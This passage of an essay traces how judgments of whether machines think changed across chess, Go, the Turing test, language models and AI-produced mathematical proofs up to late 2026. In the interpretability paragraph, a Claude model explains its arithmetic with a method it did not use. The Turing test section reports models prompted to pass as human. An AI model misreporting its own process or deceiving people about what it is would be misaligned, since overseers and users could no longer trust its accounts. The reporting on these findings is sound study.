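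He went further than his evidence, though. Deep Blue showed that chess doesn't require *general* intelligence, but that leaves open whether its search was a narrow kind of thought. His own comparison suggests that it was, since flying without flapping is still flying. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent, but thought that denying that it thinks about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies. He also admitted that a year earlier he had wrongly told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best players.

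Davis conceded that events had disproved Hofstadter's prediction, but argued that the 1996 match showed Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game and finding the program's weaknesses. Davis added that the essential point would hold even if a later program beat people. By this reasoning, the matches could not test the point, because a win for Kasparov supports it and a loss doesn't count against it.

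John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, told the Times that chess is mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He thought a machine beating us at chess was no more important than a pocket calculator beating us at sums. He said human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried that its wife was bored by the length of the games. Searle had argued since 1980 that no program understands anything merely by running, so no chess result could have changed his mind, and he kept the same criterion.

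Simon, who believed that machines could think, was also surprised. He had expected a champion program to choose its moves selectively, as people do, and admitted that he hadn't foreseen how far brute force would go. He still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking". If doubters owe an explanation when a machine wins in an unexpected way, so do believers who keep their verdict. Simon's explanation was that Deep Blue was selective too, because it recognised useless lines and discarded them.

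Kasparov changed his mind more than any of them. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (Kasparov, 1996), he described a pawn sacrifice in the first game as "a wonderful and extremely human move" and as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. He later learned that the program had calculated far enough ahead to see that it would win the pawn back, rather than relying on anything like a player's instinct. In the 1997 match, a strange move made him suspect that a person was helping the machine. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, the IBM engineer Murray Campbell eventually explained that the program had failed to settle on a best move and played one at random. By 2010 Kasparov was writing that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. He had an obvious motive for belittling the machine that beat him, but he also had a fair reason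 to lower his opinion of it, because he had twice seen signs of a mind in its play and then learned of a more mundane explanation.

In one short article, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called chess "the sternest test of our mental faculties" and computers "really quite dumb". The two views can be consistent. A person who plays superb chess can almost certainly also plan a journey and explain a joke, so chess skill is a rough sign of wider ability in people. Deep Blue could do neither, so its chess skill was much weaker evidence of wider ability.

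Much of the scorn came from people whose earlier views are not known. A columnist in Westword called Deep Blue "a glorified washer-dryer" and contrasted it with the real thought involved in going out for a hot fudge sundae. IBM itself said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf, who considered it a classic AI program, thought that IBM was equating AI with the simulation of human thought and also avoiding a label that had acquired a bad name. As in the 1950s, a company that sold computers was relabelling what they did.

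The philosopher Daniel Dennett later complained, in *Higher Games* in MIT Technology Review, about commentators who had insisted that Deep Blue's search was entirely unlike what Kasparov did. They had too little evidence to be so confident, because IBM's engineers could explain how their machine found a move, but nobody could explain in the same detail how Kasparov's brain did.

### McCarthy and the racing fruit flies

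John McCarthy, who is famous for complaining that nobody calls a thing AI once it works, was nonetheless disappointed in Deep Blue. In *AI as Sport*, a review published weeks after the match, McCarthy (1997) argued that the victory showed how little researchers understood about intelligence, because the machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds quickly. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies.

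McCarthy listed techniques that chess programmers had neglected while competing to win. People look only at promising moves, and early programs did the same, but around 1969 programmers switched to examining every move because the early programs sometimes threw out good ones. Programmers also abandoned a Soviet technique for recognising that a move which was bad in one position would probably be bad in a similar one, so their programs rejected the same moves millions of times. No chess program divided the board into regions and analysed them separately. McCarthy thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, but the programs could no longer search deeply.

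McCarthy (1989) had already complained before the defeat, in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, that the computer chess community consisted of sportsmen and businessmen who published too little science. He gave the example of an endgame that several programs had just solved for him by brute force in 3 to 20 seconds. A person solves it by noticing that the black king can't leave a small group of squares without letting a pawn through, and then deciding to walk the white king around the pawns and capture one. The person doesn't need to consider black's moves one by one.

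McCarthy had never offered chess programs credit for winning as such, so he wasn't withdrawing it when Deep Blue succeeded. He wanted researchers to learn from chess programs how thinking works, and they had learned little from Deep Blue. He wasn't hostile to chess programs, and in the 1989 talk he advised philosophers who thought machine intelligence impossible to look at how quickly the programs were improving. His disagreement with Simon was partly factual. Both men thought selecting what to look at was central to intelligence, but they differed over how much selecting Deep Blue did. McCarthy later added a footnote saying he had heard it did some, deep in the search.

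### Why chess looked harder than it was

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we do both without noticing the work involved, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it and notice the effort.

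People seem to have judged how much intelligence a task needs by how hard they find it. Chess takes years of study, so it seemed to require great intelligence, while recognising a face seemed to require none. By 1996, according to Time's *Can Machines Think?*, it was "dogma" among AI researchers that the hardest things for computers were the "simple" ones, such as small talk, faces and jokes.

This makes it look more like people were correcting an error than evading the question when they stopped treating chess as a sign of thought. But the paradox is about which tasks are hard to program, and it gives no reason to think small talk takes more intelligence than chess. It also described the computers of 1988 better than later ones. Machines now recognise faces and make small talk, so anyone who replaced chess with those tasks as their criterion would face the same choice again.

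### Hofstadter after chess

Hofstadter moved his criterion for machine thought to music and literature. In 1996 he said that they required a soul and had emotional depths that chess lacked, such as mortality, resignation and joy. He thought a machine might one day learn from experience and feel things as people do, but that for the time being this separated people from machines. He would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer ever created music or literature at an artistic level. In 2007 he still said that chess programs had nothing like human thoughts, though he admitted he would not have predicted that such a boring design could produce a champion.

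Language models changed his mind. In a summer 2023 interview, he said that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing and that he expected computers to eclipse people soon. By 2025 he was saying of these systems, "You could say they are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way" (quoted in Rapaport, 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*).

Larry Tesler and Pamela McCorduck suspected that people deny thought to machines in order to protect human uniqueness. If so, the people most attached to that uniqueness should hold out longest. Hofstadter was as attached to it as anyone and said in advance that he would hate to see a machine match it, yet he changed his mind. He is only one person, but he has the fullest public record of any doubter. In 1996 his criterion for thought was feeling things as humans do, but in 2025 he was willing to apply the word "thinking" to something alien. This change favoured machines,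 and people who complain about moving goalposts rarely mention changes in that direction.

### AlphaGo and its critics

After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested either the board game Go or filling in a tax form without being audited. There were serious technical reasons to choose Go. As McCarthy noted, a Go position can offer up to 361 moves, against about 40 in chess. Looking one move ahead for each player means considering about 1,600 positions in chess and up to 130,000 in Go. In 1989 he put the best Go program twenty levels behind the human champion and the best chess program three levels behind, and said that catching up in Go would take a totally different kind of research.

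In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and the program searched mainly along the suggested lines. It therefore did much of the selecting that McCarthy had found lacking in Deep Blue. He had also thought that a Go program would have to divide the board into groups of stones. Nobody programmed AlphaGo to do that, and it is hard to say whether its networks learned something equivalent. McCarthy died in 2011, so we don't know whether AlphaGo would have satisfied him.

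Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, argues that critics thought less of Go as soon as a machine mastered it. Before 2016, he writes, people believed the game required a creative intuition that no computer could have. Afterwards, the writer James Bridle grouped Go with chess as a narrow puzzle and contrasted it with imagination and creativity. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri stressed that its rules are fixed and its environment closed. Kate Crawford attributed AlphaGo's surprising moves to "statistical analysis at scale", and Meredith Broussard said AlphaGo wasn't intelligent because it had no consciousness.

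This is weak evidence that the criteria changed. Krašovec takes the earlier opinion from a 2014 magazine article and from a book by the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, which appeared three years after the match. He doesn't show that Bridle, Gray, Suri, Crawford or Broussard ever shared it. Some of their reasons also predate AlphaGo. Searle's 1996 objection to chess was that both players have perfect information, which is equally true of Go. The point about fixed rules and a closed environment is similar.

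Krašovec is more convincing when he examines the critics' reasoning. He grants that Crawford describes AlphaGo accurately, but she doesn't explain why analysing millions of games can't be intelligent. One could just as well dismiss Lee's play as neurochemistry because it consisted of neurons firing. Broussard also needs an argument to get from "no consciousness" to "no intelligence". But Krašovec's own verdict depends on defining intelligence as the ability to make autonomous and effective decisions in response to an environment. AlphaGo fits that definition, but a critic who defines intelligence differently can accept everything he says about the program and still disagree.

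His explanation for the denials starts from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is a simplified model that the brain makes of its own attention. People can't observe the computation behind their own intelligence, only the awareness, so they assume that intelligence and awareness always go together. They also readily imagine awareness in puppets, toys and simple programs, which causes no conflict while they feel sure that the thing is too stupid to have any. But when a machine behaves intelligently, their assumption means that calling it intelligent would commit them to calling it aware. They are certain that it isn't aware, so they deny that it is intelligent.

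This explanation fits Broussard's remark very well and Gray and Suri's hardly at all. Krašovec offers no experiment, only the historical evidence that weak programs like ELIZA charmed people, whereas people deny that stronger ones are intelligent, so recognition falls as ability rises. But Rapaport thinks the general public has already accepted language models as intelligent, which is the reverse of what the explanation predicts. Researchers could test it directly by asking one group whether a program is conscious before asking whether it is intelligent, and asking another group only about intelligence. If people deny that a program is intelligent to avoid granting that it is conscious, those who have already said it is not conscious should have less reason to deny that it is intelligent.

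### A machine passes the Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of Turing's test that most closely follows his paper. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge used a split screen to chat by text with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

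They tested three language models and a version of ELIZA. All the language models were told to convince the judge that they were human. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world.

| System | Judges chose the machine, all games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
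| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instruction | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instruction | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic instruction | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if judges could not reliably pick out the human. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 both passed with the persona, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. Turing's forecast for the year 2000 was only that a machine would fool the judge about three times in ten. Both models met that lower standard even without the persona, though not among the undergraduates.

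In 1996 Time predicted that even if computers passed the test, debate would still rage over whether they think, and it did. According to Rapaport, some people infer from the result that language models are intelligent, some accept the result but reject the inference, and others, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, dispute that the models have passed. Rapaport thinks the disagreement is partly about who does the judging. Ordinary users have a friendly conversation and compare the machine with ordinary people, whereas experts probe it aggressively and compare it with an ideally intelligent person. He would rather ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges. Jones and Bergen were cautious about their own result, and called the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence.

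Another common reply is that the Turing test measures how gullible the judge is. This objection is much older than any machine's success at the test: Jones and Bergen trace it to Gunderson in 1964 and to Hayes and Ford in 1995, and Time raised it too. A critic who held this view all along hasn't changed their criteria, but someone who accepted the test until 2025 and only then noticed that judges can be fooled can't claim to have learned something new.

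Gullibility alone can't explain a score of 73 per cent. The ELIZA games were a check on this. Judges who were guessing, or who would believe anything, should have chosen ELIZA about half the time, but the judges actually chose it in 23 per cent of games. Some of them did so because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic. Judges who knew more about language models did not consistently do better. Every game also included a real person, so a machine could win only by seeming more human than that person.

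The results do support a different objection, that the test doesn't measure intelligence very well. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more intelligent. Jones and Bergen reply that the ability to adopt a persona so easily is part of these models' flexibility. That is true, but judges mostly weren't looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a judge was talking to a human.

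Turing expected interrogators to ask about sonnets, chess and sums. Jones and Bergen suggest that, because computers now excel at logic and arithmetic, people have come to see social skill as the human ability that is hardest to imitate. If so, ordinary people have changed their criteria without saying so, but nobody ran this experiment in 1950, so there are no earlier judges to compare them with.

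The table sets the main statements side by side.

| Milestone | Criterion or expectation beforehand | Said afterwards | Did new information justify a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1996–97 | Hofstadter, 1979: only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone | Hofstadter, 1996: chess doesn't require thought, but music and literature need a soul | Yes, for dropping chess as a sign of general intelligence. It left open whether Deep Blue's search was a narrow kind of thought |
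| Chess, 1996–97 | Searle, from 1980: running a program is never enough for understanding | Searle, 1996: Deep Blue is like a pocket calculator | He made no change |
| Chess, 1996–97 | McCarthy, 1989: chess programs should help to explain how thinking works | McCarthy, 1997: Deep Blue won mainly by computing power | He made no change |
| Chess, 1996–97 | Kasparov, 1996: a pawn sacrifice gave a first glimpse of AI | Kasparov, 2010: Deep Blue was as intelligent as an alarm clock | Largely, since he learned how the program had chosen its moves |
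| Go, 2016 | Du Sautoy and others, according to Krašovec: Go needs creative intuition | Bridle, Crawford and others: Go is a narrow puzzle, or a matter of statistics | Unknown, because different people made the two sets of statements |
| Conversation, 2025 | Turing, 1950: a machine will fool an average judge about three times in ten | Jones and Bergen: the test measures humanlikeness. Other critics: it measures gullibility | Partly. The effect of the persona was new evidence, but the gullibility objection dates from 1964 |

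## What has been said of language models and AI mathematics, 2020 to 2026

Jones and Bergen's judges knew nothing about the language models except what appeared on their screens. Many critics have instead looked at how engineers build the models and concluded that nothing built that way could understand what it writes.

A language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. Engineers give it a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions, so engineers train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Since about 2024 they have also given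 models mathematical and programming problems with checkable answers, had them write out long chains of intermediate steps, and reinforced whatever led to correct answers. Companies call these systems reasoning models. "It only predicts the next word" is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it leaves out the later stages and what the parameters compute in order to predict well.

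### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus has never seen an island, but it learns which words tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

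Bender and Koller argue that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants. Because training text contains only the words, they argue, a system that learns from nothing else can't learn what they mean, however much text it gets. Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the idea its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where they wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words by probability but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They thought that readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to words coming from a person. Weizenbaum had explained ELIZA's success in much the same way. Most of the 2021 paper is about other problems, such as the energy that training uses and the prejudices in text from the internet.

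In the octopus story, Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained on text would fail when someone needed practical help with something new. They tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the story's bear emergency and on the sum "Three plus five equals", and it did badly at both. Later models manage both easily. Bender and Koller also claimed that the octopus wouldn't understand its own advice, even if the advice happened to be good. No output can refute that claim, so someone who has held it since 2020 hasn't changed their criteria.

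But Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn from the form of language alone, which describes fewer systems than it used to. Engineers now also train many models on images and on whether the programs they write actually run. Anyone who uses the argument today has to say why these additions aren't enough for understanding. Bender was still a prominent critic in autumn 2026, when Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quoted her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI. The article adds that journalists are awed by people from the industry and ignore its critics or treat them as a token sceptical voice. This criticism of the coverage could be right whether or not the models understand language.

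A 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT came out, asked 480 researchers who worked on language whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports that 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer give an example of why test scores didn't settle whether language models understand. A model called BERT did almost as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments, but other researchers found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, and that people and language models may have different kinds.

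### Looking inside the models

Both arguments depend partly on what a model computes between reading a text and continuing it, and researchers have since begun to examine this. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and it was almost always right. To check whether the model used this information, they altered the activity to represent a different position. The model then predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

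The Othello model was therefore doing more than recalling which moves tend to follow which. It had formed a representation of the board from the moves, because that helps predict them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models stitch text together haphazardly. It matters less to the claim about meaning, since Othello is a closed game and representing a board doesn't obviously connect a model to things in the world, such as bears.

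Models don't always form such a coherent picture of what they are trained on. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. It gave valid routes nearly every time, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers contained impossible streets, some of which ran over others. Closing one per cent of the real streets cut the model's accuracy to about two thirds, whereas a driver who knew the city would have found a way round.

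In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of their Claude models adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer, while another determined that it must end in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. The model had computed the sum rather than repeated one, but not by the method it described. Klowden and Tao suggest that the ability to explain a creative process might separate human work from AI work. The Claude result is a difficulty for this suggestion, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with the process. People also misreport how they reached their conclusions, so some of them would fail the test too.

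These findings have made Mitchell and Krakauer's question easier to study. Researchers can now ask whether a particular model uses a concept or a shortcut for a particular task, and they have found examples of both. "Parrot" describes a model quite well when it uses a shortcut, but poorly when it uses a concept.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a critical study of reasoning models. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models might have seen the problems in training, so they used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 32,767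 for fifteen. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers along a row, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying people across a river with rules about who can be left with whom.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds failed completely past a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of room to write more. The Apple team then gave them a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it, and they still failed at about the same point. The team concluded that the models had basic limits in reasoning and could not follow exact procedures consistently.

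Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed as an author the Claude model that had helped write it. The largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and some models wrote that they were stopping for that reason. The river puzzle had no solution for six or more pairs of people in a boat that held three, but the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving it. When Lawsen asked models for a short program to print the moves for fifteen discs, they wrote it correctly. He later explained that his paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, though it was right that the larger river puzzles were impossible.

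The limit on output can't explain all the failures. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, pointed out that they stumbled even with eight discs, which require only 255 moves and fit easily within the limit. A Spanish team repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and largely agreed with him about Hanoi. They agreed with Lawsen about the river puzzle, because models solved versions with more than a hundred pairs once the team tested only solvable versions.

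There is still good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, but that doesn't by itself show that their thinking was an illusion. A person doing 255 moves in their head would almost certainly make a mistake, and might sensibly ask to write a program instead, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't think. The strongest evidence for the Apple team's view is that the written method didn't help the models, whereas it would greatly help a person with pencil and paper. Even so, that is a reason to doubt one ability, and the same models had done better than ordinary models on moderately difficult puzzles.

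### The case that human-level AI has arrived

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, took the opposite view in Nature in February 2026. (This is Leon Bergen, not the Bergen who ran the Turing test study.) Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. They argued that people hold machines to a higher standard than one another. In their view, we count a person as generally intelligent without requiring them to be perfect, know every subject or outperform everybody else, and no human has all the abilities that critics ask of machines. Their evidence included the Turing test result and success at expert-level problems in many fields. They reasoned that general intelligence best explains such wide competence, as it does when we judge strangers by what they say and do.

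They also responded to the usual objections. They argued that models are not parrots, because models solve problems that are new to them. They said that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different, and that a language model can predict what happens to a glass or a pillow dropped on a tile floor. They thought that intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, and that a system can be intelligent without goals of its own. Models learn from far more data than children do, but they argued that this doesn't affect whether models are intelligent, just as how somebody became an expert doesn't affect whether that person is one.

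Marcus, one of the critics, thinks that test scores overstate what models can do and that models remain unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where general intelligence matters most. The disagreement is partly about how to measure intelligence. AI systems compare well with any one person if intelligence is an average over many tasks, since few people can both prove theorems in algebraic geometry and translate Tamil, but an ordinary adult may still do better if intelligence means having no strange gaps in ability. Chen and colleagues have a good reply to critics who ask for perfection, but a weaker one to a critic who asks only that a machine that does hard things also do easy ones reliably, because most people meet that condition.

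The writer Robert Wright defends a similar conclusion on different grounds. In Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, he grants that the founders of AI were wrong to expect that researchers would first describe human thought and then build it into machines, but he believes that training has produced systems that carry out the core functions of the human mind. Work like the Othello study can help show how closely these systems' workings resemble ours, whereas Chen and colleagues would credit the models with intelligence even if the resemblance were slight.

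### Tests that researchers had good reason to replace

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued against inferring intelligence from skill, because developers can produce as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking account of what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. By this definition, Deep Blue had almost no intelligence despite its great skill at chess, because it could not learn anything else.

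Each puzzle in Chollet's test, ARC, shows the solver a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, perhaps by filling in enclosed shapes or continuing a line until it hits a wall. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on other puzzles should help only a little. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent when it could use far more computing power.

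Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier language models could not. He also said it wasn't generally intelligent, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He was already preparing a second version of the test. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and o3 scored about 3 per cent on it, against an average of 60 per cent for ordinary people. By early 2026 the best systems had passed that average too. A third version replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal.

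Chollet resembles the critics McCorduck complained about, who answer each success with a harder test, but he kept the same definition throughout and changed only the puzzles. He admitted that o3 had made real progress, and he had said repeatedly before its success that passing the test wouldn't amount to general intelligence. In December 2024 he said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard he would have to concede once such tasks run out, though he can keep looking for them as long as he likes.

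OpenAI dropped another well-known test, SWE-bench Verified, because it had stopped measuring what it was supposed to. In this test, a model has to fix real bugs in published software, and its repairs are graded by running tests on them. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, records that OpenAI made the decision in February 2026 for two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which made their scores too high. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct repairs, which made the scores too low, and someone looking for excuses to belittle the models would have had no reason to mention this.

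Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from specialists in many subjects, have risen in a similar way. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent in November 2026. These figures exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because Phan and colleagues had kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed low scores at first, and because Fable 5.2 was allowed to use tools.

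Despite the name of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Phan and colleagues said at the start that a high score would demonstrate expert knowledge on questions with definite answers but would not by itself show general intelligence. A 2025 review found published evidence against the official answers to more than a quarter of the chemistry and biology questions, and the exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on the new set in October 2026.

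### Mathematicians and AI proofs

When a language model solves an open mathematical problem, its success is harder to dismiss as recall of an answer from its training data, because nobody knew the answer. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) said we would know more about language models by the end of the decade, when we could see whether they had learned to reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves, or "even" produce original mathematical proofs. He didn't claim that any of these would amount to thinking, but the "even" suggests that he thought proofs would be the hardest.

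He had part of his answer within about three years. In September 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reprinted, he described getting help with a proof from GPT-5. The model's first suggestion was wrong, and he told it why. "It thought some more, apologized, and tried again", he wrote, and after a few rounds it gave him something useful, much as a graduate student might. He joked that AI had finally reached the most "quintessentially human" of activities, proving a kind of technical result in quantum computing. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone also tried them, and were surprised to find that they could help produce new results.

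The first result that many mathematicians argued over came in May 2026. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most *n* to the power 1 + o(1), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. An internal OpenAI model disproved this. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for May, 2026*, explains that the model used advanced algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with about *n* to the power 1 + ε such pairs. The ε was only about 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive ε refutes the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

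Some mathematicians described this as they would describe a colleague's work. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes one as saying that AI was capable of original and ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood was less impressed. In remarks that OpenAI published with the result, and that a reader of Marcus's newsletter quoted, she said that the experts who commented on the solution would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier and they had spent as long looking for one. She may be right, but most specialists believed the conjecture, so nobody had assembled them to refute it, and deciding to look for a counterexample was part of the achievement. Her remark is also about how hard the problem was for people, and nobody would have doubted that a team of number theorists who solved it in a few weeks had been thinking.

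Aaronson (2026), in *On hope*, described a rare instance of critics rejecting the result itself instead of arguing about what it meant. He complained of persistent commenters who insisted that, despite appearances, AI had not solved this problem or any other important one, and who called him both a shill for AI companies and their dupe. This is his own exasperated summary of what anonymous opponents said, so it is a poor guide to how common the view was.

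People described what Deep Blue did as search, and it could list every legal move. Mathematicians have no such list, so the word fits AI mathematics less easily. People had worked on another Erdős problem for 60 years, always starting from Erdős's own approach through probability, before an AI model proved it. Physics World reports that the model took a different route, which led to a correct proof in less than a page. A critic can still call this search through a space of possible arguments. But Herbert Simon thought that human problem-solving was selective search too, so calling it search doesn't distinguish the machine from the mathematician unless the critic also says what human search has that the machine's lacks.

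The results after that came too fast for much debate about each. OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. On 6 October 2026 the company released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into parts, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, counted solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of three hours of computing each.

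Aaronson titled his post about all this "The Mathocalypse". In it he quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction. She was well placed to recognise a rearrangement of familiar ideas, which is what a parrot would be expected to produce.

In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how prime numbers are distributed that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The result would probably have satisfied the discussant who in 1960 wanted a machine to prove Fermat's last theorem. The first version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, ran to 17.4 million lines. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Nobody could have read all of the original,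 so for a time people knew that the hypothesis was true without understanding why. Klowden and Tao had expected that people would have proofs they didn't understand.

Few of the experts who reacted to that month's results argued about whether a machine had been thinking. Mowshowitz quotes Aaronson's reaction, a mild obscenity repeated four times in capitals. In the summer, an OpenAI model solved a problem about quantum games that Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote of "a complicated mix of feelings" and of results whose importance he felt deeply. Fortune (2026) described mathematicians as relegated to the role of shepherds. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Their five working groups covered the evaluation of research, coordinated action, open-source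 tools, formal proofs, and collaboration with AI companies, according to Planet Musings' *Proofs and Prompts* (2026).

Even so, their everyday language had changed. Aaronson wrote that GPT "refuted" a conjecture and "thought some more", without putting the verbs in scare quotes or defending them. Such words are weak evidence of a considered belief, since people also say that a thermostat thinks it is cold. But the usage resembles what Turing forecast for the year 2000, at least among people who had just seen a machine do their kind of work.

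### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, has commented on language models since GPT-2. In 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger who expects AI to become far more intelligent than people and thinks it may kill them, challenged him to a public debate in September. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and restated his arguments instead. Alexander replied that at each stage of AI's development, Pinker had seemed to find it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was.

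Alexander traces this to 2019, but the fullest early statement is Pinker's June 2022 essay for Aaronson's blog. Marcus and Ernest Davis had been collecting silly mistakes by GPT-3. For example, it could not give the number of trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought huge amounts of training text could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world.

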